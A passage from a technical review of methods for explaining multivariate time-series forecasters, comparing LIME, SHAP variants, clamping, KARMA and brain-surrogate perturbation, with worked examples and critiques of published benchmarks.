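Σₘ π(wₘ) ( f(wₘ) − g(wₘ) )² + Ω(g)

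where f is the forecaster, wₘ is an altered window, π is its weight, and Ω(g) is a penalty that grows with the complexity of g. The penalty keeps the explanation short.

In the running example, LIME explains a forecast of z with coefficients of 0.6 for y(t−1), 0.3 for z(t−1) and zero for the other seven inputs, apart from any shrinkage caused by the penalty. These are the forecaster's own coefficients, so for a linear model, one local explanation per target gives the whole graph.

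For a nonlinear model, LIME's fitted coefficient depends on which copies count as close to the recorded input. Suppose the forecast is u³ and the recorded value of u is 0, where the true slope is zero. If the weighted copies of u are normally distributed around 0 with standard deviation s, the fitted coefficient is 3s², which is 0.03 for s = 0.1 and 3 for s = 1. The coefficient also varies between runs because the copies are random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook such uncertainty.

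Ribeiro and colleagues also proposed describing a whole model by showing a person a small set of representative predictions with their explanations, chosen to avoid repetition. This gives the person examples to generalise from rather than a graph.

### SHAP

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) divides up the difference between one forecast and the average forecast. The paper that introduced it, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), treats an explanation as a simple additive model:

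forecast = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M

Here φ₀ is the average forecast over some background data, M is the number of inputs, and each remaining φ is the score of one input. LIME finds its weights by regression, whereas SHAP takes them from Shapley values, as *The Need for Standardized Explainability* (2020) explains. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who produced it.

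To compute a score, SHAP needs to know what the model would forecast if it had only some of the inputs. Let v(S) be the average forecast when the inputs in a set S keep their recorded values and background values replace the rest. Now add the inputs one at a time in some order. An input's contribution is the change in v when it joins, and its score is the average contribution over all possible orders. Raykar, Jati and colleagues (2023), in *TsSHAP*, write this as

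φᵢ = (1/M!) Σ_R [ v(Pᵢ ∪ {i}) − v(Pᵢ) ]

where R runs over the orders and Pᵢ is the set of inputs that come before i.

In the earlier forecast of z, y(t−1) = 10 and z(t−1) = 2. If y averages 7 and z averages 6 in the background data, the average forecast is 0.6 × 7 + 0.3 × 6 = 6.0. The score of y is 0.6 × (10 − 7) = 1.8, and the score of z is 0.3 × (2 − 6) = −1.2. Together they account for the difference between 6.0 and the actual forecast of 6.6. With a baseline of zero, z contributed +0.6, so changing the baseline reversed the sign of its contribution even though the forecaster and the window stayed the same.

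SHAP tests inputs in combination, so it can find dependencies that clamping misses. The forecaster in the earlier example uses the lower of two identical sensor readings. If both sensors read 10, raising one of them doesn't change the forecast. With a background value of 4, SHAP starts with both sensors at 4. Restoring one to 10 leaves the forecast at 4, and restoring the other raises it to 10. SHAP credits this 6-point rise to the sensor restored last. Each sensor is last in half of the orders, so each gets a score of 3.

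Calculating SHAP scores exactly requires many model runs because it tries every set of inputs. Nine inputs form 512 sets, which is manageable, but a window with 50 series and 20 lags has 1,000 inputs and far too many sets to try. Software therefore uses shortcuts for particular kinds of model or takes random samples. In the sampling version that Saluja and colleagues describe, an input's score is the average, across samples, of the forecast with the input minus the forecast without it.

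One version of SHAP, which I will call independent SHAP, draws the replacement values from the background data without regard to the inputs that stay fixed. Conditional SHAP draws them from the distribution of the replaced inputs given the fixed ones.

Independent SHAP can create off-distribution inputs. Conditional SHAP avoids this but can credit an input that the model never uses, as a worked example below shows.

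### Versions for time series

Several methods adapt LIME and SHAP to sequential data. TimeSHAP extends SHAP to recurrent networks and other sequence models, and scores whole time steps as well as individual series.

Raykar and colleagues' method, TsSHAP, explains forecasts of a single series, with or without outside inputs such as discounts. They run the forecaster at successive points in the series' history, train an ensemble of decision trees to imitate its forecasts, and apply a fast version of SHAP to the trees. The trees use understandable features, such as sales three days ago, the highest sales of the past three days, the weekday and public holidays.

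The scores are easy to read, but they describe the trees that imitate the forecaster, not the forecaster itself. If the forecaster relies on sales seven days ago and the trees use the weekday instead, their forecasts may be almost the same while the scores show the weekday as important. A feature such as a three-day maximum also has no single lag, so it can't become an arrow in a lagged graph.

FIT, WinIT and Dynamask use more carefully chosen replacements for hidden values. FIT draws the replacement from a generator trained to produce plausible values given the observed data, and measures how far the model's predicted distribution shifts. WinIT adds up such shifts over a window of later predictions, so it can assign importance to an input whose effect is delayed. Dynamask learns which parts of a window to hide and replaces them with a blurred version of the series. Queen, Hartvigsen and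 colleagues argue in *Encoding Time-Series Explanations through Self-Supervised Model Behavior Consistency* that altered series may still be off-distribution. For classifiers, they train a separate explainer that avoids feeding altered series to the original model.

Li, Ravikiran and Gautam (2026), in *NVExplain*, produce a matrix of lags against forecast steps. They slide a window along the series and measure how much the model's embedding, its internal summary of the window, changes at each step. The score for lag j and forecast step h is

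S(j, h) = Σ m(a) exp(−a / s_h), summed over a = 0, …, j − 1

where m(a) is the change in the embedding a steps back and s_h is a chosen constant that grows with h. A final step turns the scores for each h into shares that add up to 1.

This matrix isn't a dependency graph because it doesn't identify source or target series, and computing it doesn't test whether changing an input changes the forecast. The printed formula adds only positive terms as j grows, so the oldest lag always gets the largest share. But Li and colleagues' example map is concentrated on recent lags, so their code may number the lags in the opposite direction.

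In the paper's tests on weather data, replacing the method's top-ranked lags changed the forecast clearly more than replacing others at 96% of forecast steps, compared with 65% for TimeSHAP. On influenza data, the method reached 67%, behind integrated gradients at 76%. The tests did not include a baseline that simply ranks recent lags first, so it is unclear how much the embedding contributes.

### Averaging local scores into a graph

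To build a graph from SHAP, an analyst can explain every target in every window and average the absolute scores:

A(i, j, ℓ) = mean over windows of | φ(i, j, ℓ) |

Here i is the source, j the target and ℓ the lag. The array has the same shape as the influence tensor, and the same rules can turn it into a graph. Averaged gradient-based scores of this kind have recovered accurate graphs in simulations, so local methods can produce one.

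The values in the two arrays still mean different things. For a linear forecaster with coefficient a, independent SHAP gives

φ = a × (recorded value − average value)

while the clamping response is |a| times the distance from the recorded value to the clamp. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, its values lie 0.25 from their average on average, so the SHAP array has 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20 for the arrow from x to y. A clamp at 1.0 gives 0.40.

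The ratio varies with how each input behaves, whereas a factor of two for every arrow would not matter. Suppose a relief valve opens in one hour out of 1,000 and changes the forecast by 50 when it does. Its average absolute SHAP score is only 0.1, because the valve is nearly always closed, which is close to its average state. Clamping it open changes the forecast by 50 in almost every window. An engineer checking the model for safety needs the clamp, because it shows how much the valve could change a forecast. SHAP is more useful to someone asking what drove last year's forecasts.

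SHAP scores need to be converted to absolute values before they are averaged. In a linear model, every input's signed scores average to exactly zero if the windows being explained are also the background data, because each score is proportional to the input's deviation from its average, and these deviations cancel. A graph built from signed averages would therefore be empty, however strongly the forecaster depended on its inputs. Raykar and colleagues use absolute values in their global explanations. LIME's coefficients don't cancel in a linear model, but they can in a nonlinear one. For example, temperature's coefficient in a forecaster of electricity demand can be positive in hot weather and negative in cold weather.

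Averaging can hide behaviour that occurs only in rare regimes, even when the values averaged are absolute. Suppose that in a forecaster of electricity prices, the gas price has a coefficient of 0.9 during the 5% of hours when supply is tightest and zero otherwise. Its average coefficient is 0.045, so a spurious but constant coefficient of 0.05 would rank higher, although the gas price matters far more in the hours when electricity prices are hardest to predict.

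Averaging can also join arrows that are never active together. If the forecaster uses A to predict B only in summer and B to predict C only in winter, the averaged graph shows a path from A through B to C. But if the delays are short, a change in A never affects C through B. Averaged clamping responses have the same weakness.

One remedy is to make a separate graph for each known regime. If the regimes are unknown, the analyst can record each response's average and the share of windows in which it exceeds a cutoff. The gas price would then appear as an input with a strong effect in 5% of windows. UnCLe's maps, which change over time, serve a similar purpose.

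### A test with three models

In July 2026, *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) tested 11 local methods on models with known rules. Each model forecasts the next value of one series from the last two, an older value x₁ and a newer value x₂. In the first two cases, the data follow

x₂ = d x₁ + noise

and the models are

f₁ = b x₂

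f₂ = b x₂ + c x₁

An explanation should give x₁ a score of zero for f₁, which doesn't use it, and a positive score for f₂. The remaining case has no noise, so x₂ = d x₁ exactly, and the model is

f₃ = b x₂ + c ( x₂ − d x₁ )

The part in brackets is always zero in the data, so f₃ and f₁ give identical forecasts there. The paper therefore counts zero as the correct score for x₁ in f₃ too.

| Method | Score of x₁ in f₁ | Score of x₁ in f₂ | Score of x₁ in f₃ |
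|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer in the paper | 0 | above 0 | 0 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Saliency | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Temporal integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
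| FIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

KernelSHAP is a standard way to estimate SHAP scores. ShapTime is a version of SHAP for time series, and TS-MULE is a version of LIME. Saliency is the slope of the model's output with respect to each input value, and SmoothGrad averages that slope over noisy copies of the input. Integrated gradients averages the slope between a baseline and the recorded input, then multiplies it by the difference between them.

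Only Dynamask gets all three right, but most cutoffs would remove its score of 0.01 for f₂. TS-MULE gives f₁ the same score, which the paper counts as an error.

The paper states a theorem that SHAP gives x₁ a nonzero score in a case like f₁, however it replaces missing inputs. The table contradicts this, since KernelSHAP gives x₁ a score of 0.00. The average forecasts of f₁, with all averages set to zero, show why:

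| Inputs kept at recorded values | Independent SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 0 | b d x₁ |
| x₂ | b x₂ | b x₂ |
| both | b x₂ | b x₂ |

The score of x₁ is the average of the change when x₁ joins an empty set and the change when it joins x₂. Both changes are zero under independent SHAP. Under conditional SHAP, the first is b d x₁ and the second is zero, so the score is half of b d x₁. The theorem therefore holds for conditional SHAP but not for independent SHAP.

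The paper's proof uses a measure of how the expected forecast changes with x₁, considered alone. That measure does conflate direct and mediated dependence, but the paper then extends the result to SHAP, LIME and TimeSHAP in general. LIME with independently altered inputs would also give x₁ a coefficient of zero, because f₁ is linear and doesn't contain x₁.

The saliency scores imply that c and d are both 0.5. With these values, clamping x₁ from 0.2 to 1.0 in the same models leaves f₁ unchanged, moves f₂ by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, and moves f₃ by 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20 in the opposite direction. Clamping therefore passes the first two tests and fails the one on f₃, as slopes do.

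Whether this is a mistake depends on what the graph is for. If a transmission error corrupts x₁, the forecast of f₃ changes and the forecast of f₁ does not. The model graph, as defined at the start, describes the function itself, so the graph of f₃ should have an arrow from x₁. Someone who only wants to describe behaviour on the recorded data can reasonably leave the arrow out.

### DAG-faithfulness and the transition tensor

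The paper that set the three-model test bases its correct answers on a criterion called DAG-faithfulness. A directed acyclic graph (DAG) is a set of arrows without loops. In the paper's reference graph, an input gets an arrow to a forecast only if the forecast still varies with that input across the data once all the other inputs and forecasts are known. An explanation is DAG-faithful if its graph implies the same independencies as the reference graph.

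The definition does not work for f₃. There x₁ determines x₂, so x₂ cannot vary once x₁ is known and gets no arrow either. The graph is therefore empty, although the forecast depends on the series. The paper nevertheless draws an arrow from x₂ to the forecast. Including the other forecasts among the known quantities causes another problem. If one temperature reading drives two forecasts, either forecast can reveal the temperature, so neither gets an arrow from it.

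A later version of the definition avoids the second problem by conditioning only on the other inputs. It replaces DAG-faithfulness with two requirements. Models that agree on the data must receive the same scores, and an input's score must be zero if the forecast is independent of it given the other inputs. These requirements are too weak on their own, since an explanation that gives every input a score of zero satisfies both. FIT and WinIT gave x₁ a score of zero in the test.

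A method can use realistic replacement values and still pass the test on f₂, which FIT and WinIT fail. If x₁ and the noise both have variance 1, x₁ still has a variance of 0.8 once x₂ is known. Replacing x₁ with a fresh draw from this conditional distribution would change f₂ by about 0.5 on average. It would leave f₁ unchanged. It would also leave f₃ unchanged, because the only possible replacement in that test is the recorded value. A perfect conditional generator would therefore pass all three tests, so the zeros for f₂ must come from how FIT and WinIT compute or aggregate their scores, or from poorly trained generators.

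The paper proposes storing explanations in a transition tensor, an array over source, target and lag:

T(i, j, ℓ) = mean over windows of the local influence of i at lag ℓ on j

The graph includes an arrow wherever |T| exceeds a cutoff. T has the same structure as the influence tensor, and the paper doesn't specify how to measure local influence. But it averages the local influences before taking the absolute value, so with signed SHAP scores and a linear model, positive and negative scores would cancel and every entry of T would be zero.

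For real data, the paper suggests checking a missing arrow by, in effect, clamping its input, which should leave the forecast unchanged. For f₃, this check would reject the graph that the paper calls correct, because it tests the whole function, while the two requirements describe behaviour on the data.

### KARMA

Tunyi (2026) takes a different approach, called KARMA, in *Global Explanations for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting Models via K-Order Markov Approximations*. KARMA approximates the forecaster with a Markov chain, a table of probabilities for the next state given the last few states, and extracts the graph from that table.

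Tunyi first divides each series into two to five bins, such as low, medium and high. He then looks for the shortest history the forecaster needs. For each length K, he keeps the last K steps of a window, replaces everything older with a fixed stretch of values, and measures the average change in the forecast. He chooses K*, the smallest K for which some replacement keeps this change below a tolerance ε.

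The next step is to estimate P_j(s | h), the probability that the forecast of series j falls in bin s after the binned history h. The strength of an arrow from series i at lag k to series j is

ρ = Σ_h π(h) × ½ Σ_s | P_j(s | h) − mean over x of P_j(s | h with i at lag k set to x) |

where π(h) is how often the history occurs. Suppose there are two bins and the forecast of y is always in the same bin as the last value of x. If x is high, the probability of a high forecast is 1. Averaged over both possible bins for x, it is 0.5. The two distributions differ by 0.5 for each bin, so ρ = 0.5, the largest possible value with two bins. An input that makes no difference has ρ = 0. KARMA keeps the arrows whose ρ exceeds a cutoff λ.

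The same table shows which histories lead to unusual forecasts, so it keeps some of the information about regimes that a single average loses. It also marks histories with too few observations for a reliable estimate.

Tunyi tested KARMA on five linear forecasters with known coefficients. The table uses Kendall's τ to compare each method's ranking of past inputs with their ranking by true coefficient size, added up over targets. A τ of 1 means the two rankings are the same, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

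| Series | Longest lag | Real arrows | KARMA precision | KARMA recall | KARMA τ | TimeSHAP τ | WinIT τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 3 | 7 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| 6 | 3 | 9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 8 | 4 | 14 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

KARMA found every real arrow in the first four systems and 10 of 14 in the largest. In the system with seven real arrows, it also reported three false ones.

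Coarse bins can cause false arrows. Suppose a series has variance 1, the forecast is half its latest value, and the top bin for both starts at 0.43. The forecast is in the top bin only if the latest value exceeds 0.86. If neighbouring values are alike, a latest value in the top bin is more likely to exceed 0.86 when the previous value was also high. The table then gives the previous value some influence, although the forecaster doesn't use it.

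The rankings are weaker evidence for KARMA than they seem. Tunyi left integrated gradients out of this comparison because on a linear model it returns the coefficients, which he regarded as uninformative. Returning the coefficients would have earned this much simpler method a perfect 1. Clamping would score 1 too if each response were divided by the size of the change. Exact independent SHAP, run separately for each target on standardised normal series, would also produce the right order, so TimeSHAP's lower scores don't show a general weakness of Shapley values.

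On real data, Tunyi removed the quarter of time steps that each method ranked highest and measured how much the forecasts changed. He tested three datasets and three networks. KARMA clearly led only on electricity transformer data with a convolutional network, where it scored 0.71 and the next best method scored 0.49. In the other tests, it was close to the best method or behind it.

Tunyi says that the forecaster is "provably insensitive" to inputs older than K* and gives them a certified score of zero. The test behind this is useful because it queries the forecaster directly, but it establishes only that the average change in the forecast is below a tolerance, ε, not that it is zero. For a network trained on Beijing air pollution data with a 24-hour window, KARMA chose K* = 4, where the average change was 0.046 and the tolerance was 0.049. An input from 12 hours earlier that shifted the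 forecast by 4 in one window out of 100 would add only 0.04 to the average, so it could still be given a certified score of zero.

The Beijing example also applies the label to series whose estimated influence is below λ. This claim is weaker because it relies on the table of probabilities rather than direct queries. With 11 series, three bins and four lags, there are about 10²¹ possible histories, and the data contain only a tiny fraction of them. The error bound assumes that every altered history also occurs in the data, which is unlikely at this size. Even then, it guarantees only that the chance of adding any given false arrow is below one half. With 484 possible arrows, that would allow a graph with more than 200 false ones. KARMA's actual graphs may be much better than the bound guarantees.

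### Impossibility theorems for local scores

A local score may also be a poor guide to how the model behaves near the window it explains. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the forecast minus the average forecast over a baseline. It is linear if, in a model that adds up separate functions of each input, each input's score depends only on that input's function. Integrated gradients has both properties, as does the form of SHAP that treats inputs as independent.

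For example, suppose a model has one input, with a recorded value of 0 and a baseline that is −1 or 1 with equal probability. If the forecast is 0 at the recorded value and −5 at both baseline values, completeness fixes the score at 0 − (−5) = 5. The forecast could be rising, falling, or flat as the input increases through 0. The score is 5 in all three cases, so it doesn't determine how a small increase in the input would change the forecast.

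Bilodeau and colleagues' general theorem covers any two kinds of behaviour near the recorded input, such as a rising forecast and a falling one. Let sensitivity and specificity be the probabilities of identifying each kind correctly, taking the worst case over all models that behave that way. For any rule based only on the scores,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Random guessing achieves the same. The theorem requires a baseline that includes values outside the neighbourhood of interest and a class of models flexible enough to contain the necessary piecewise linear functions, such as neural networks of reasonable size. As in the example, the proof takes any behaviour near the recorded input and any desired score, and constructs a model that has both by adjusting the forecasts further away.

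Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages, since the worst case may not be typical. For a simple family of curves with random coefficients, the sign of the score disagreed with the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained neural networks on eight real tabular and image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing at whether to raise or lower an input and whether the model was sensitive to it. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did better on simple tables, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

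The theorem doesn't cover gradients, which correctly describe sufficiently small changes, or LIME, whose scores aren't complete. It also doesn't cover conditional SHAP, because linearity would require a score of zero for x₁ in f₁, but conditional SHAP gives half of b d x₁. This isn't a reason to prefer conditional SHAP, since the theorem fails to apply only because the method gives credit to an input that the model ignores.

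The theorem also doesn't rule out graphs made from averaged scores, because it concerns the scores for one prediction, and scores from many windows contain more information. If the model has a single input and the baseline consists of the same windows being scored, an average absolute SHAP score of zero means that the forecast was the same in every window. But the size of the average doesn't show whether raising the input raises the forecast.

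*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that separate scores for each input can fail even on very simple functions if one group of inputs is correlated. Scores for whole groups can succeed in such cases. This result may matter more for lagged inputs. Neighbouring lags of a smooth series are a natural group, although scoring them together no longer identifies the exact lag.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to find out and then running the model repeatedly to measure it. Clamping is one such measurement, so the analyst doesn't have to infer the answer from a score designed for another purpose.

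### When a local explanation is the better tool

Many practical questions concern a single forecast. Raykar and colleagues give the example of a retailer who wants to know why the sales forecast for a particular day is much higher than average. A graph can show that the forecaster uses discounts, holidays and last week's sales, but not which of them raised this forecast. SHAP can show how much each input raised or lowered it, and the scores add up to the difference between the forecast and the average. Clamping responses generally don't add up this way, as the two identical sensors show.

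The same method can also produce what Raykar and colleagues call a semi-local explanation, which covers a period such as the next four weeks of sales. This is often a better choice than a global average when a forecaster's behavior changes with the seasons.

Local explanations may also be easier for people who don't work with models to understand. Saluja and colleagues built a sales forecaster for Futurice, a Helsinki consultancy that wanted to know how its sales activities affected the deals it closed. They report that LIME and SHAP "greatly helped lay humans" understand the predictions. This is evidence that people found the explanations useful, but it doesn't show that the scores described the model accurately or that more sales activity would bring more deals.

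A retailer who wants to know what a 60% discount would do to the forecast should run the forecaster again with that discount. A SHAP score can't replace this test because it compares the current discount with its average.

The two kinds of explanation work well together when a forecast looks wrong. If a flood forecast jumps overnight and SHAP attributes most of the rise to one gauge, an engineer can inspect that gauge before anyone issues a warning. If the gauge is faulty, the graph shows which other forecasts use its readings and how many hours later the error will reach them.

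## Tests on systems whose structure is known

In simulated data, the true dependencies are known, so an extracted graph can be checked against them. Redden and colleagues tested clamping on 78 simulated datasets. Forty come from four small systems, ten from each. In the fork, one series drives two others. In the V-structure, two series drive a third. In the mediator, one series acts on another through a third, and in the diamond, one series drives two others, which both drive a fourth. Ten more come from Lorenz-96 with ten variables and run for 50 to 5,000 time steps. The other 28 are simulated brain scans of 5 to 50 regions, with noisy, indirect measurements that blur events in time.

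### How well clamping recovers the arrows

The table shows the average structural F1 for CausalFormer's own graph and for the graphs obtained by clamping each of four models: a plain multilayer network (MLP), a convolutional network (CNN), a recurrent network (LSTM) and CausalFormer itself.

| Data | CausalFormer's own graph | Clamping, MLP | Clamping, CNN | Clamping, LSTM | Clamping, CausalFormer |
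|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| V-structure | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Mediator | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Diamond | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Lorenz-96 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Brain scans | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

Clamping raised CausalFormer's F1 by a median of 0.014, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.124). The average on the fork fell from 0.79 to 0.75, although Redden and colleagues call the changes "consistently non-negative".

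They also report that on every type of data, at least one of the four clamped models had a higher average F1 than all five competing methods. This comparison is generous to clamping because the best model varies with the type of data, and an analyst with real data wouldn't know which one to pick. The CNN does best on three of the small systems, the LSTM on the V-structure, and CausalFormer on the rest. Always clamping CausalFormer would have come second to that model's own built-in graph on the fork and tied with it on the V-structure.

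The choice of model matters most on Lorenz-96, where F1 ranges from 0.48 to 0.73. A graph drawn without using a forecaster can reach about 0.53 on this system, so the graphs from the MLP and the CNN are no better than guesses.

Clamping improves the lags more. Precision of delay is the share of correctly found arrows whose lag is also right. Across the 50 datasets with known lags, clamping raised this precision by a median of 0.30 compared with using CausalFormer's own lags (p = 1.9 × 10⁻⁶). The next table adds TCDF, which builds its graph during training.

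| Data | TCDF | CausalFormer's own lags | Clamping, MLP | Clamping, CNN | Clamping, LSTM | Clamping, CausalFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| V-structure | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Mediator | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Diamond | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Lorenz-96 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

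Part of the gain reflects how poor CausalFormer's own lags were. On the four small systems, TCDF gave better lags than any clamped model, but it found the arrows less reliably, and precision of delay doesn't penalise missed arrows. The MLP shows the opposite pattern on the fork, with an F1 of 0.80 but wrong lags on more than half of its correct arrows.

The near-perfect lag scores on Lorenz-96 are weak evidence that the method can identify lags. Each variable's rate of change in that system depends on the present values of its neighbours, so every real dependency should have a lag of one step. A method that always assigned a lag of one step would score 1.00, the same score as the older method cMLP.

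Redden and colleagues also counted errors on the brain scans, with a reversed arrow counting as two. Clamping CausalFormer gave 67 errors for every 100 real arrows, compared with 69 for CausalFormer's own graph and 73 for PCMCI+, a version of PCMCI. Clamping found 63% of the real arrows, up from 57%, and the share of false arrows fell from 27% to 23%. These improvements are small, and each figure varies by about 20 points between datasets.

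Arrows from a series to itself (self-arrows) inflate these scores. Suppose five brain regions each depend on their own past, and five more arrows connect different regions. A graph with only the five self-arrows has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67 even though it shows no connection between regions. In the example that Redden and colleagues illustrate, CausalFormer's own graph consists almost entirely of self-arrows. Clamping added real arrows between regions and reached an F1 of 0.80. A separate F1 for arrows between different series would show how often this happens.

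Redden and colleagues trained all the models in these tests themselves, with the same mask in front of each. They fixed the training settings for each type of network and did not tune them for forecast accuracy. The tests are therefore weak evidence about forecasters already in use, which may rescale every window, predict many steps at once or have been trained on thousands of unrelated series.

### Model errors and probe errors

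When an extracted graph differs from the data graph, either the forecaster learned different dependencies or the probe gave a wrong result. Either could explain the MLP's score of 0.48 on Lorenz-96. The MLP may have learned the wrong dependencies, in which case the graph could accurately describe a poor model. It may instead have learned the right ones, in which case the error could come from the single clamp at the start of the record, which may have been close to the recorded value for several variables.

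The two errors can cancel. In the example of the two river gauges, the best forecaster for gauge B uses the last reading from gauge A, although no water flows from A to B. A probe that missed this dependency would leave out the arrow from A to B and score higher on the benchmark than a probe that described the forecaster correctly. A high F1 score therefore doesn't prove that a probe describes the forecaster correctly.

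Changing one thing at a time helps locate the cause of a missing arrow. If the arrow appears when the analyst clamps the same model at another time or to another value, the first probe failed to detect a dependency the model had learned. If it stays missing under every probe but appears in a second model trained on the same data, the first model probably never learned it. The forecast error also helps, because the amount of noise in a simulation is known. If the noise has variance 1, a forecaster with a mean squared error of 1.3 has failed to capture some of the predictable structure. An error of 1.01 is weaker evidence about whether the model learned the right lags, since a model can split its weight between two neighbouring lags with almost no increase in error.

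A cleaner test uses a forecaster whose rule is known. The analyst can write the three equations of the running example as a program, treat it as the trained model and probe it. The correct answer is four arrows with known lags, and any other result is an error in the probing method, because no training took place. Tunyi tested KARMA this way on linear forecasters with known coefficients.

Linear rules are too easy to be the only test. A better set of tests would also include a variable that affects another at two separate lags, two variables that influence each other, and a rule that outputs the lower of two identical sensor readings. The published clamping procedure would fail on the first two, and it would fail on the third if the clamp raises the reading. In a benchmark of trained models, these failures would appear only as a slightly lower F1.

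If the model is small enough, the analyst can also try every combination of changes. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) did this inside a small network that plays an arcade game. They disabled its nodes and links one at a time and in groups, then compared the contributions that each approach assigned to them. As with the two sensors, the group tests matter because functions often depend on several elements acting together.

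### Weaknesses of simulated benchmarks

Researchers rely on simulations because real series with a known causal graph are rare. In *Embracing the black box*, Stein, Shadaydeh and Denzler trained networks to read a lagged graph directly from data rather than probing a forecaster. They needed thousands of labelled examples, which they generated with a simulator that records every cause, adds independent normal noise, and allows no effects within a time step. They discarded any randomly generated system that was unstable.

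These choices are reasonable for a first test, but they guarantee most of the conditions under which the data graph and the best forecaster's graph agree, and those conditions aren't guaranteed in a river or a market. Stein and colleagues found that their networks worked on new series if the training and test systems shared most of their dynamics. Probing has no such training stage, but its settings can still be tuned too closely to a benchmark.

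Redden and colleagues chose their clamp values partly by trying values between 0 and 1 on the benchmark data. Performance was stable over a wide range, but the best results came near 0 for brain scans and near 1 for the small systems, so they used those. Someone with a new kind of data has no true graph for checking which extreme works better. Choosing the value on some systems and testing it on others would give a fairer estimate of performance.

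The 50 datasets behind the result on lags are also less varied than their number suggests, because they contain only five causal structures, each simulated ten times. The tiny p-value shows that the improvement over CausalFormer is repeatable on those five structures, but it doesn't measure how often clamping would help on others. The brain scans are more varied and realistic, but their true lags are unknown, so finding lags, which clamping does best, was tested only on the simplest data.

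### Surrogate brains

In neuroscience, researchers can compare a probed model with the effects of stimulating real brains. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping effective connectivity by virtually perturbing a surrogate brain*, trained a small network on each person's resting brain scans to predict the next scan from the previous three. They then raised the latest signal in one region and recorded how the forecasts for the other regions changed. They call the method Neural Perturbational Inference, or NPI. The influence of region i on region j is

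E(i, j) = mean over t of [ f_j( x(t) + Δeᵢ, x(t−1), x(t−2) ) − f_j( x(t), x(t−1), x(t−2) ) ]

where x(t) holds the signals of all regions, eᵢ selects region i, and Δ is half a standard deviation of the signal. Averaging over every moment in the record avoids the main weakness of a single clamp. The method keeps the sign of each response, so it can tell excitation from inhibition, although influences that change sign will partly cancel. It perturbs only the latest scan, so it measures influence at a lag of one scan, or 0.72 seconds, and ignores whatever the network takes from the two earlier scans.

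Luo and colleagues first tested NPI on a simulated recurrent network with random connections. The responses NPI estimated had a correlation of 0.95 with those produced by perturbing the simulator itself in the same way. The result hardly depended on the size of the perturbation, but larger networks needed much more data. On a public set of simulated scans with 5 to 10 regions, NPI separated real connections from absent ones almost perfectly.

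In a third simulation, with 66 regions, Luo and colleagues perturbed a region's input current and read the simulator's true response four scans, or about 2.9 seconds, later. They used this delay because brain scans measure blood oxygen, which follows neural activity by several seconds. A lag between two scanned signals therefore does not measure how long a nerve signal takes to travel between the regions.

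The comparison on real data used NPI's maps, each covering 360 regions, averaged over 800 volunteers. The reference came from 613 people with epilepsy, whose doctors had stimulated points inside the brain and recorded the electrical responses elsewhere. NPI's averaged map had a correlation of 0.33 with this reference, compared with 0.20 for a map built from plain correlations between the resting signals, the usual measure of connectivity.

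A correlation of 0.33 means that NPI accounts for about 11% of the variation in the stimulation responses, compared with 4% for plain correlation. That is an improvement, but it is not the strong agreement that Luo and colleagues claim. Plain correlation is also an easy method to beat, because it has no direction and can't separate direct links from those that pass through a third region. A linear forecaster would be a harder test of whether the neural network adds anything. Distance may also account for part of the agreement, since neighbouring regions tend to have similar signals and to respond when doctors stimulate one of them.

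NPI's maps were much more consistent with one another than with the stimulation data. The average maps from two separate groups of participants had a correlation of 0.864. Repeating the analysis therefore gives nearly the same map, but this isn't evidence that the map is right, because the method can make the same mistake in both groups.

After Luo and colleagues removed the weak connections from the maps, 86% of those that remained ran in both directions. The rule that allows one arrow per pair would have kept only the stronger direction and discarded nearly half of the remaining connections.

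Stimulation is an imperfect reference. *Predicting the effect of micro-stimulation on macaque prefrontal activity* notes that the current excites a cluster of cells around the electrode, which can pass the activity on to distant cells, and that it can also excite nerve fibres running past. The measured responses therefore mix direct and mediated effects, whereas NPI's one-step response is meant to be direct. The patients and the volunteers were also different people. Even a perfect map of direct influences would have a correlation below 1 with these data.

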